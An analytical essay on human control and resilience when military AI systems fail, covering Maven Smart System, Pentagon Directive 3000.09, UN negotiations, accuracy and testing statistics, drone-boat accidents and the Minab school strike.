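# Human control and resilience when military AI systems fail

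## Military AI systems and what it means for people to control them

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that once took human eyes or judgment, such as finding a vehicle in a satellite image, merging reports from many sensors, drafting a plan of attack, steering a drone and, in some weapons, choosing targets. Human control over this software is people's practical ability, in the time available, to understand, direct, refuse and stop what it does. An operator with a stop button and two seconds to think has only nominal control. Resilience is a force's ability to keep performing its mission through a failure and to recover afterwards. It supports human control because a commander who cannot do the job without a system will hesitate to switch it off.

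### Decision support, uncrewed vehicles and autonomous weapons

Decision-support systems sort information or recommend actions to the people who make decisions. They do not fire weapons themselves, so they affect a battlefield only through people who act on their output.

Partly autonomous uncrewed vehicles handle some tasks themselves, often navigation or the last stretch of an attack. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 strike on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. But each quadcopter could correct its course after losing the radio link with its pilot, and could identify and rank targets with onboard computer vision (software that recognises objects in images).

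An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons are older than the current wave of AI. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and destroys radar transmitters by itself, and Just Security says it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. More recently, the Russian V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area and destroys itself on its target), can reportedly find and attack targets where jamming has cut off radio control. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a weapon is autonomous. Some analysts call the Turkish Kargu-2 drone fully autonomous because of reports that forces in Libya used it against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes that.

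### Maven Smart System

The best-documented American decision-support system is Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main contractor. The fullest public description of the system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compiled from Pentagon demonstrations, Palantir documents and the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. The United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

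The inputs include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written documents. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. Many of the sensors that supply this data use custom formats that other systems cannot easily read. Analysts used to move between disconnected terminals, sometimes carrying printouts.

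Users now see a single map. Computer-vision models search live drone or satellite video and draw a yellow box around a possible target, and a human analyst is supposed to confirm or correct the label. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user then selects the target and checks which aircraft or other weapons are nearby. An algorithm proposes and ranks the options, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the surveillance feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. The older process was slow, but it may have given more people a chance to query a bad label before anyone acted on it.

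Large language models, which read and write ordinary text, were added to Maven later through a Palantir product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Until the spring of 2026, the underlying model was Anthropic's Claude. One tool lets users ask questions about documents they have uploaded, another provides assistants that draw on the organisation's own information, and a third lets staff build small functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that the models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, and can find patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections. Users may then have to check a summary of several thousand detections, which is harder than comparing one yellow box with the picture inside it and can't be done at a glance.

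By May 2025 Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users. Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months, and CSIS infers from this that it would reach roughly 80,000 by May 2026. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, announced that Maven would become a programme of record, meaning it would have a formal place in the Pentagon's budget.

### Malfunction, misleading output and loss of access

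The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) uses the word "failure" for almost everything that can go wrong with a weapon. The causes it lists range from human error and coding mistakes to jamming, decoys, cyber-attacks and situations that nobody anticipated. This breadth is sensible for designers, but it hides a practical difference for the people using a system, because what they should do depends on how the failure appears to them.

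In a malfunction, the system stops, crashes or does something it was not designed to do. For example, Maven's map might freeze, or a drone might turn the wrong way. The user can generally see that something has happened. Their job is then to stop the system, make it safe and switch to a fallback, which is a prepared way to do the task when the AI system is stopped, wrong or missing.

A misleading output is a wrong result from a system that appears to be working normally. For example, the system may draw a yellow box around a bus, marking it as a military target. A stop button does not help until somebody suspects that the output is wrong, and people often do not because of automation bias. This is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, or to miss what the machine does not report. Calibrated trust and data literacy help protect against this. Calibrated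 trust means relying on the system only as much as its reliability in the situation at hand justifies. Data literacy is the ability to ask where data came from, how old and complete it is, and what conclusions it can support.

In a loss of access, the system may still work but the user cannot reach it. Jamming, a damaged data centre or a contract dispute can cause this. In 2026 Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to permit "any lawful use" of Claude and drop terms restricting its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which obliged military vendors to remove Claude from products they used in Pentagon work, and President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. CSIS reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, conceded that the department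 had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting another model to classified networks took a lot of work. Anthropic went to court, with mixed results by the spring. Maven's users had months of warning, but a unit under jamming would not. It would go straight into degraded operation, continuing its mission without some of its systems, data or communications.

### Approving, supervising or only switching on

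People can have different roles in a machine's use of force. A person may approve each action before it happens, which specialists call human in the loop. A person may instead watch the machine act and veto its actions when necessary, which is called human on the loop. Or a person may only switch the weapon on, after which it chooses and attacks targets by itself. Just Security roughly matches these roles to the Pentagon's terms semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous, and autonomous. The Pentagon classifies operator-supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon because they can also attack without a person's approval, even though an operator can veto the attack.

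Which arrangement applies depends on how people use a weapon as well as how it is built. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and the drones can carry out a whole mission alone. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that once an Altius has identified a potential target, the operator must still decide whether to engage. By that account, users operate a weapon capable of autonomy as a semi-autonomous one, and new orders could allow autonomous use without any change to the hardware.

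The situation can also change between a human's approval and the strike. Under the Pentagon's definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen, such as a particular formation of tanks. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A human approved the formation, but no human has looked at the individual vehicles now in view, and the Pentagon's rules don't make clear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one.

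American doctrine may be moving along this scale. In April 2026, a few weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, the US military approved a revised targeting manual but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the text, and NDTV published its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a shift from systems in which humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. These statements can both be true, since the official was describing current systems and the chapter is about future ones.

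### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is the directive already quoted, issued in 2012 and reissued by the Pentagon in January 2023. Its central requirement is that designers make autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The U.S. Department of Defense does not define "appropriate". In a 2016 statement at the United Nations, American diplomats said the vagueness was deliberate because the right level changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. This is reasonable, since a missile-defence gun and a drone that hunts for targets may need different levels of judgment. But the vagueness also means that nobody can test a weapon against the phrase alone, so the directive constrains designers mainly through its more concrete requirements.

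The U.S. Department of Defense requires weapons to be robust enough "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures". Its glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. The department adds that this does not mean removing the risk by never engaging targets. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, and the term includes unacceptable collateral damage.

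Operators must have an interface that trained people can readily understand, shows which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's, and gives "transparent feedback on system status". Such feedback helps with malfunctions but less with misleading outputs, because a system that misidentifies a bus as a launcher with high confidence will report its status as normal.

The weapon must finish its attack within a period, an area and other limits that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator before continuing. Trained operators must also have clear procedures to activate and deactivate the system's functions. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. Only the definition of operator-supervised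 weapons includes the stronger guarantee that a person must be able to intervene and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable, even when the weapon has failed.

The U.S. Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts some, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed platforms against incoming attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Before fielding, the reviewers check that somebody will watch for changes in the weapon's environment, data and use that could cause failures. In effect, this monitoring checks whether the weapon is still within its operating limits, the conditions in which testing has shown that it works well enough to use.

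Maven probably falls outside the directive, which expressly excludes systems that are not weapons. There is some room for argument, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to cue potential targets to operators. Just Security also finds it unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action would belong.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year afterwards. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* gives the signing date as 5 June 2026, so the deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon had not published a new version by the end of September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian newspaper report that draws on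 The Washington Post. The 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

In the memorandum, the White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". This is close to the definition of human control above, but it doesn't mention time. The White House also tells agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or block an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. That provision protects the government's control over its suppliers, but a force could have that control without its operators being able to control the machine, or the reverse.

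### Other states and the United Nations

Other governments have used different words. In its 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and accepted that this could mean limits set in advance as well as live supervision. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI include "governability", which closely follows the American principle on disengaging and deactivating systems that misbehave. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China instead described the weapons it considers unacceptable. Their features include having no human control throughout the task and being impossible to stop once started. A weapon with a working off switch could therefore fall outside the category even if its operator did not understand what it was doing.

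The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In September 2026 the United States and Russia forced safeguards out of the experts' draft, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Adevărul reports that a requirement that the weapons work predictably and safely was also removed.

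On 21 November the convention's members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiations. But some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States and Russia both opposed binding rules. Decisions under the convention need consensus, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* explains, so any wording on human control that emerges by 2028 will have to be acceptable to both countries.

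## Finding out how a system fails before relying on it

Someone has to test each system to work out its operating limits, because a unit cannot learn from any of these rules whether a particular system will recognise a truck under snow. The testers start by writing down the job and its setting: which objects the system must find, through which sensors, in what terrain and weather, using data of what age, and against what kind of enemy. They then vary those conditions until performance drops. The force sets the limits some way short of that point and tells users what they are.

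How well a system must perform depends on how people use its output, so one system may need different limits for different uses. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery. Software that finds only 60% of the vehicles in those pictures could still help an analyst decide which to open first, but the same software would be a dangerous basis for a strike that nobody else checked.

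### Maven's recognition figures

The best-known public figures on Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time overall, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. The analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*.

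The 30% score in fog matters more for setting operating limits than the 60% overall score. The overall score depends on the mix of conditions in the test, so a unit operating in fog should base its plans on the fog score.

A single percentage also doesn't show which kind of error a system makes. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) separates precision, the share of a system's labels that are right, from recall, the share of real objects that it finds. Suppose 100 military vehicles are in an area and the software draws 80 boxes, 60 of them around those vehicles. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. The 20 wrong boxes may put civilians in danger, and the 40 missed vehicles may surprise troops who don't know they are there. The public Maven figures do not separate precision from recall.

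Military Times was still quoting these figures in March 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published newer ones. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has "improved dramatically" since 2024, but its main evidence is about productivity. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven performed as well as an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. This is a large reduction in labour, but it does not measure how often the labels were right. Manson told Burnett and Kelly (2026) of NPR that people had assured her the errors could be reined in rather well. She thought the claim needed continual testing.

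*Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from the think tank SCSP, argues that computer vision is mature and that American agencies are too slow to use it. But it bases this on two functions, spotting changes against a known baseline and monitoring objects over time. Software could do both well and still confuse types of vehicle in heavy rain. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has invited companies to put their computer-vision models through a 90-day accreditation process. This may produce better evidence, but it would help outsiders only if the agency published scores by terrain and weather.

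### A failure analysis, step by step

Testing shows how often a system fails. Designers can use a failure analysis to work out what happens after a failure, and they can begin it before they have a working system. Larwood and colleagues, who work at the company Synoptix, start with a diagram that has one lane for the person and one for the machine, with every action shown as a box in one of the lanes. An arrow that crosses between lanes is an interaction, and the analysts list all of these. For each interaction, they answer general questions about failure, use the answers to identify specific failures for the system, and trace the causes and effects of each failure through the diagram.

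The example, which their abstract describes as an assistant for a command-and-control system, is an imaginary air traffic control tool that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. They took the idea from an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to bring in an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency. When an aircraft in the example asks for an unplanned landing, the controller and the software each work out where to fit it into the queue, and the controller then chooses between the two plans.

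The analysts ask how often the software's recommendations are acceptable and whether the bad ones follow a pattern. They ask whether the same input always produces the same answer, and whether a tiny change in the input can produce a very different one. They also check how the software handles and reports uncertainty, and whether its performance declines gradually or suddenly near its operating limits. The analysts can use these questions to identify specific possible failures in the landing queue, such as a recommended order that keeps changing or one that takes the controller too long to understand.

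The second failure can be caused by unfamiliar data or by software that overreacts to small changes. It can lead to two opposite problems. A controller who has seen several baffling recommendations may start ignoring all recommendations, including good ones. Or the controller may accept a plan without understanding it. Larwood and colleagues suggest warning users when conditions approach the system's limits, though they admit that these limits can be hard to detect. They also suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in how they accept recommendations.

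An armed force also needs to know how fast harm follows a failure and which fallback applies, and their steps cover neither. For the landing queue, the time available depends on the aircraft's fuel, and the fallback is the controller's own plan, if the controller has kept making one. Targeting can leave less time. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to cross-check was eroding. At 5,000 a day, Maven would process one target about every 17 seconds. If a proper check took ten minutes, about 35 people would have to be checking targets at all times.

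For a targeting tool of this kind, the analysis might begin with entries like these:

| Function | Possible failure | Who would notice | How fast harm follows | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label vehicles in drone video | Marks a bus as a missile launcher | An analyst who watches the video, but not one who reads only the list of targets | Minutes, if a strike follows | Two analysts identify the vehicle without the label |
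| Show protected sites | Omits a school because the record is old | Someone who compares the record with a recent image | As soon as a weapon lands | Staff check the record's date and get a new image |
| Summarise reports | Adds a statement that no report contains | A reader who opens the original reports | Hours or days, through a bad plan | Staff read the originals |
| Display friendly units | Freezes but still looks current | A user who checks the time of the last update | Minutes, as units move | Units report by radio and staff plot them by hand |

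If the only accurate entry in the third column is "nobody", the force has found a misleading output that will feed into a decision, and it needs to add a check or restrict the system's use.

### Where failures come from

Many failures begin with conditions absent from the training data. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, recounts the book's example of models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also performed poorly with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The software may give no warning that its results are unreliable. Military Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting tool that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021 while reporting 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson called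 the tool "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

Software that works as designed can still produce wrong results if its data is out of date. At least 168 people died when a Tomahawk missile hit the school in Minab. Military Times reports that sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had made the target coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school. Satellite images show that a wall separating the school from a neighbouring military compound appeared between 2013 and 2016, so the record may have been about a decade out of date. Former officials blamed people rather than AI for supplying Maven with stale data. That distinction matters little for a failure analysis, because users rely on the data as part of the system. Testers should deliberately feed in old and incomplete records and check whether anything on the screen shows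 how old they are.

An enemy will also try to deceive the software, and camouflage and decoys still work. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives, where targets are out in the open. Larwood and colleagues warn that small, deliberate changes to an input can also produce large changes in a modern AI system's output, and that this weakness may be impossible to remove entirely. A test against an opponent who stands still and hides nothing will therefore overstate the system's performance.

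Language models invent statements because they compose text by predicting which words are likely to come next. A model summarising reports can write that a bridge will carry tanks when none of the reports mention the bridge, and the sentence will read like the true ones around it. Testers can look for this by removing the answer to a question from a set of documents and counting how often the model answers anyway. They should ask each question several times, because the model's output is partly random by design.

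Ordinary software faults and confusing screens have killed people. *Machine Failing*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes the Patriot missile-defence battery that failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The Patriot's computer had a timing error that made its tracking less precise the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to run the computer for so long without restarting it. According to the Army psychologist John Hawley, an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

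The "normal accidents" view holds that complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly will sometimes fail in ways that nobody could foresee. Scholars of "high reliability organisations" reply that some groups, such as the crews of American nuclear aircraft carriers, manage dangerous technology safely through experience, deference to expertise and willingness to learn from mistakes. *Machine Failing* objects that both schools start too late, after the force has fielded the system. Military software often follows a "waterfall" process, in which officials set the requirements first and operators try the product near the end. By then the developers have missed hazards that operators would have spotted, and those that operators do find are too expensive to fix.

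The article supports this with the 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes*, the 2003 Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the 2017 collision of the USS *John McCain* with a tanker. It also cites a study of military aviation mishaps that traced 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage. The explanation is persuasive for the control panel, but for Dhahran it goes too far in ruling out organisational remedies within the Army, since a clear order to restart the computer every few hours would also have helped. Both explanations support letting operators use early versions for as long and as roughly as they would in a war.

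### The drone-boat and counter-drone failures of 2025

Anduril builds quickly and tests often, and in 2025 several of its tests went wrong in public. In May the US Navy tried to launch and recover more than 30 drone boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software, off California. More than a dozen rejected their inputs and automatically idled as a safety measure, according to a November 2025 report in The Wall Street Journal that the blog post *"Fake It till You Make It," Huh?* (2025) quotes at length. The idle boats became a hazard to other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them ashore. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But in a follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration immediately.

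On 23 June a drone boat under tow in a California harbour capsized the towboat and threw its captain into the water. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the drone had received an "inadvertent command" that turned on its engine (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). According to a passage from Manson's book reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled …* (2026), an operator on the dock had accidentally disabled the lock that kept the drone out of autonomous mode. Its software, from the defence contractor L3Harris, required it to stay 80 metres from every other object, so it sped away from the towboat while still tied to it.

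The software was following a rule that made sense at sea. Anyone analysing how the tow could fail would have had to ask what the drone boat would do if autonomous mode came on by mistake, who could see which mode it was in, and how the captain could stop it. The captain could not take control, and another captain had to put a boat between the drone and the man in the water. The episode lasted about three minutes. Afterwards the programme added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. L3Harris said that the operator was not its employee and defended its software's record.

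In July, a drone boat stalled during another Navy test off California, and a second boat hit it and vaulted over its deck while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. Reuters' *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025) attributed both the collision and the capsizing to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, according to Reuters' sources. In August, an interceptor crashed during a test of Anduril's Anvil counter-drone system and started a 22-acre fire in Oregon, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*.

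Anduril answered that tests exist to find faults. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* quotes the company's reply: "We do fail … a lot." Anduril said that it runs thousands of tests a year, that the press had picked out a few, and that it had fixed the fault behind the May towing before testing resumed. This is a good defence of failing in tests, since a company that never had a failed test would probably be testing too gently. It is a weaker answer to the sailors, who were complaining about safety violations and about what the company's representatives had told them. It also doesn't address Ukraine, where some soldiers of the SBU security service stopped using Altius drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets, according to the Journal's sources. Anduril concedes that its early drones struggled with Russian jamming and says that it redesigned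 one of them, the Ghost, with Ukrainian feedback.

The Navy has continued its drone-boat programme. Manson writes that in 2025 the people running it were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. In July 2026, Defense News' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reported that the Navy had used the GARC, the type of boat in the towing accident, in a live-fire exercise.

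### What a clean test record can show

Even if a repaired boat passes its next 30 tests, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 10%. If the boat fails with probability *p* on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers find the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, because a higher failure rate would make such a clean record very unlikely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which is 10% for 30 tests. Statisticians call this value the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

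A system that passes 30 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as about 10%, and after 300 such trials the rate could still be about 1%. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Even a 1% failure rate can mean many errors in a large campaign. If 1% of the targets on the first day of the Iran war had been misidentified, that would have been more than ten targets.

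The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real task, and war undermines both. The boats that idled in May were running the same software, and a fault in shared software can stop a dozen boats at once. If the outcome depends mostly on the day's weather or radio conditions, 300 runs over ten days may be closer to ten trials than to 300, and ten trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26%. If 270 of the runs took place in desert and 30 in snow, the force has only 30 trials' worth of evidence about how the system performs in snow.

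An enemy makes this worse by looking for the conditions in which the system fails and then creating them. Software updates can also make earlier trials irrelevant, so testers have to decide how much of the old record still applies. A clean record of finding targets means little unless somebody knew the right answers, because a misleading output that nobody noticed would have been recorded as a success. The bound is best read as the most that a test can establish. Anduril's total of thousands of tests a year likewise matters less than the number run on each product, in each condition, since its last major change.

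### Two weeks or several years

Ukraine can approve a cheap drone for military use in about two weeks, while an expensive Western aircraft or missile system may spend years in testing. Two weeks is too short to show that a drone rarely fails, but frequent failures are tolerable for some drones. Anduril says that jamming early in the war left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15%. A unit with plenty of cheap drones can send another when one fails, and the manufacturer may learn within days what went wrong. Russian jamming also changes quickly, so a drone tested for two years might arrive prepared for jamming that Russia no longer used.

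That argument depends on failures doing little harm to anyone, including people on the ground. A drone that loses its signal and falls in a field is a small loss, but one that mistakes a civilian car for a military truck can kill civilians, however little it cost to build. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final strike decision to a human operator, which makes quick approval much easier to defend. The case for quick approval weakens as drones begin to choose their own targets.

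Longer testing makes sense when a failure could kill the crew or many bystanders, when the force has only a few copies of the system and no substitute, or when thousands of users will depend on the same software. Missile defence meets all of these conditions. A targeting platform such as Maven partly meets them, because although it seems easy to update, it can spread one error to every headquarters that uses it. Long testing can still be poor testing, as the Patriot's control panel showed. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has cut staff at its central testing office.

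Anduril argues that an 85% solution now is better than a perfect one that arrives too late. Whether that is right depends on what happens in the other 15% of cases. If the drone merely misses, the argument is reasonable. A force can also approve a system quickly for a narrow job and approve wider uses later. After two weeks of trials, for example, it might allow a new drone to attack armoured vehicles in open country by day, with an operator confirming each target. It would allow use at night or in towns only after testing the drone in those conditions.

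## Noticing that a system is wrong while it is in use

Even a system that stays within its operating limits will sometimes be wrong, and someone has to notice in time. A misleading output is harder to notice than a breakdown because a wrong label looks the same on screen as a correct one. The user can recognize the error only by knowing something that the label doesn't show.

A system's good record makes its remaining errors harder to find. If a system is right 98% of the time, an analyst who checks 50 labels will find one mistake on average. Experiments on automation bias have shown that most people look less carefully after dozens of correct labels. Feedback also tends to come late. A drone that loses power falls within seconds, but an analyst who approves the wrong building may not learn of the mistake for days, if ever.

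### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, a few hours into the war with Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Parents were hurrying there to take their children home, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so much of what outsiders know comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. In their fullest account, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), they described an accumulation of smaller mistakes and several missed chances to catch them.

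Casualty counts differ. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Cohen's (2026) *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites Iranian state media reports that 168 children and 14 adults died. Amnesty International counts 156, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

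The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Washington Post found that satellite images show a wall separating it from the base by 2015, its own entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls next to a soccer pitch. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes how easily anyone could have found the school online.

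The American target database still listed the site as a Guard facility. An intelligence analyst noticed the changes there in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, according to a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). But the tool was not linked to the military's official database for developing targets, and nobody passed the analyst's remarks to commanders. Other people reviewed the building several more times over the following years without correcting the database.

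Targeting officials were also using imagery that nobody had updated for seven years. Its age explains less of the error than it seems to, because the imagery would date from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the pitch were already there. The classification was apparently older than the imagery, and people seem to have kept it without checking whether the imagery still supported it.

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault. CSIS says the first day's total of more than 1,000 targets was ten times what was possible before Maven. Staff had only days to assess and approve the list because talks with Iran had collapsed shortly before, according to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven let them do in several minutes much of the list preparation that had taken hours in past conflicts. The Minab site was entered into Maven with its old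 classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed it, and confidence that it was a military site remained high throughout.

Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, according to officials cited by Bloomberg. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. An analyst who believes that the software checks for old records will take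 the absence of a warning as good news, even if the software makes no such check.

CNN's reporting seems to contradict this. According to Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, the Pentagon's target-development platform included alerts about information that needed rechecking, and senior commanders in a hurry bypassed them. "It was obviously old info," one of CNN's sources said. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in the target databases but not in front of everyone who worked in Maven, though neither report establishes that. The two problems need different remedies. Engineers can add a missing warning, but if commanders override warnings, somebody needs the authority to hold a target until staff have checked it.

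### Whether people or AI were to blame

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former officials blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists years before a war. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have revealed the school. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the United States had spent decades preparing targets in Iran, and that it would be surprising if this one had not already been on a list.

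They are probably right about where the error came from. People misclassified the site, or failed to reclassify it, long before Maven's software handled it. But that doesn't explain why the error survived until the missiles were launched. The officials cited by Bloomberg gave overreliance on Maven's AI as one of several causes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports a view that fits both accounts. Former officials said that the systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do, while the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

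Some early commentary attributed a larger role to the language model Claude than the evidence supports. Defense One (2026) cautions that Claude was only one component of Maven. No published account shows that a language model chose the school.

### The age and source of the data

The easiest check is to look at who collected a piece of information and when. Software can check the dates for a thousand targets in moments. This catches records that nobody has touched for years, but it misses new information that is wrong. An old judgment can also get a recent date. If an analyst corrects a spelling in a ten-year-old entry and saves it, the entry may look new. A useful display would therefore show separate dates for the latest image, the classification, and the last time somebody compared the two.

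Warnings about old intelligence also become less useful when there are too many of them. According to Aydogan, much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. If hundreds of entries carry the same alert, a commander can't obey every alert and still launch the opening assault, but ignoring them all makes the alerts useless. A military could instead make the warning binding where a mistake would do the most harm. For example, the system could prevent staff from submitting an old entry in a built-up area for approval until they attach a recent image.

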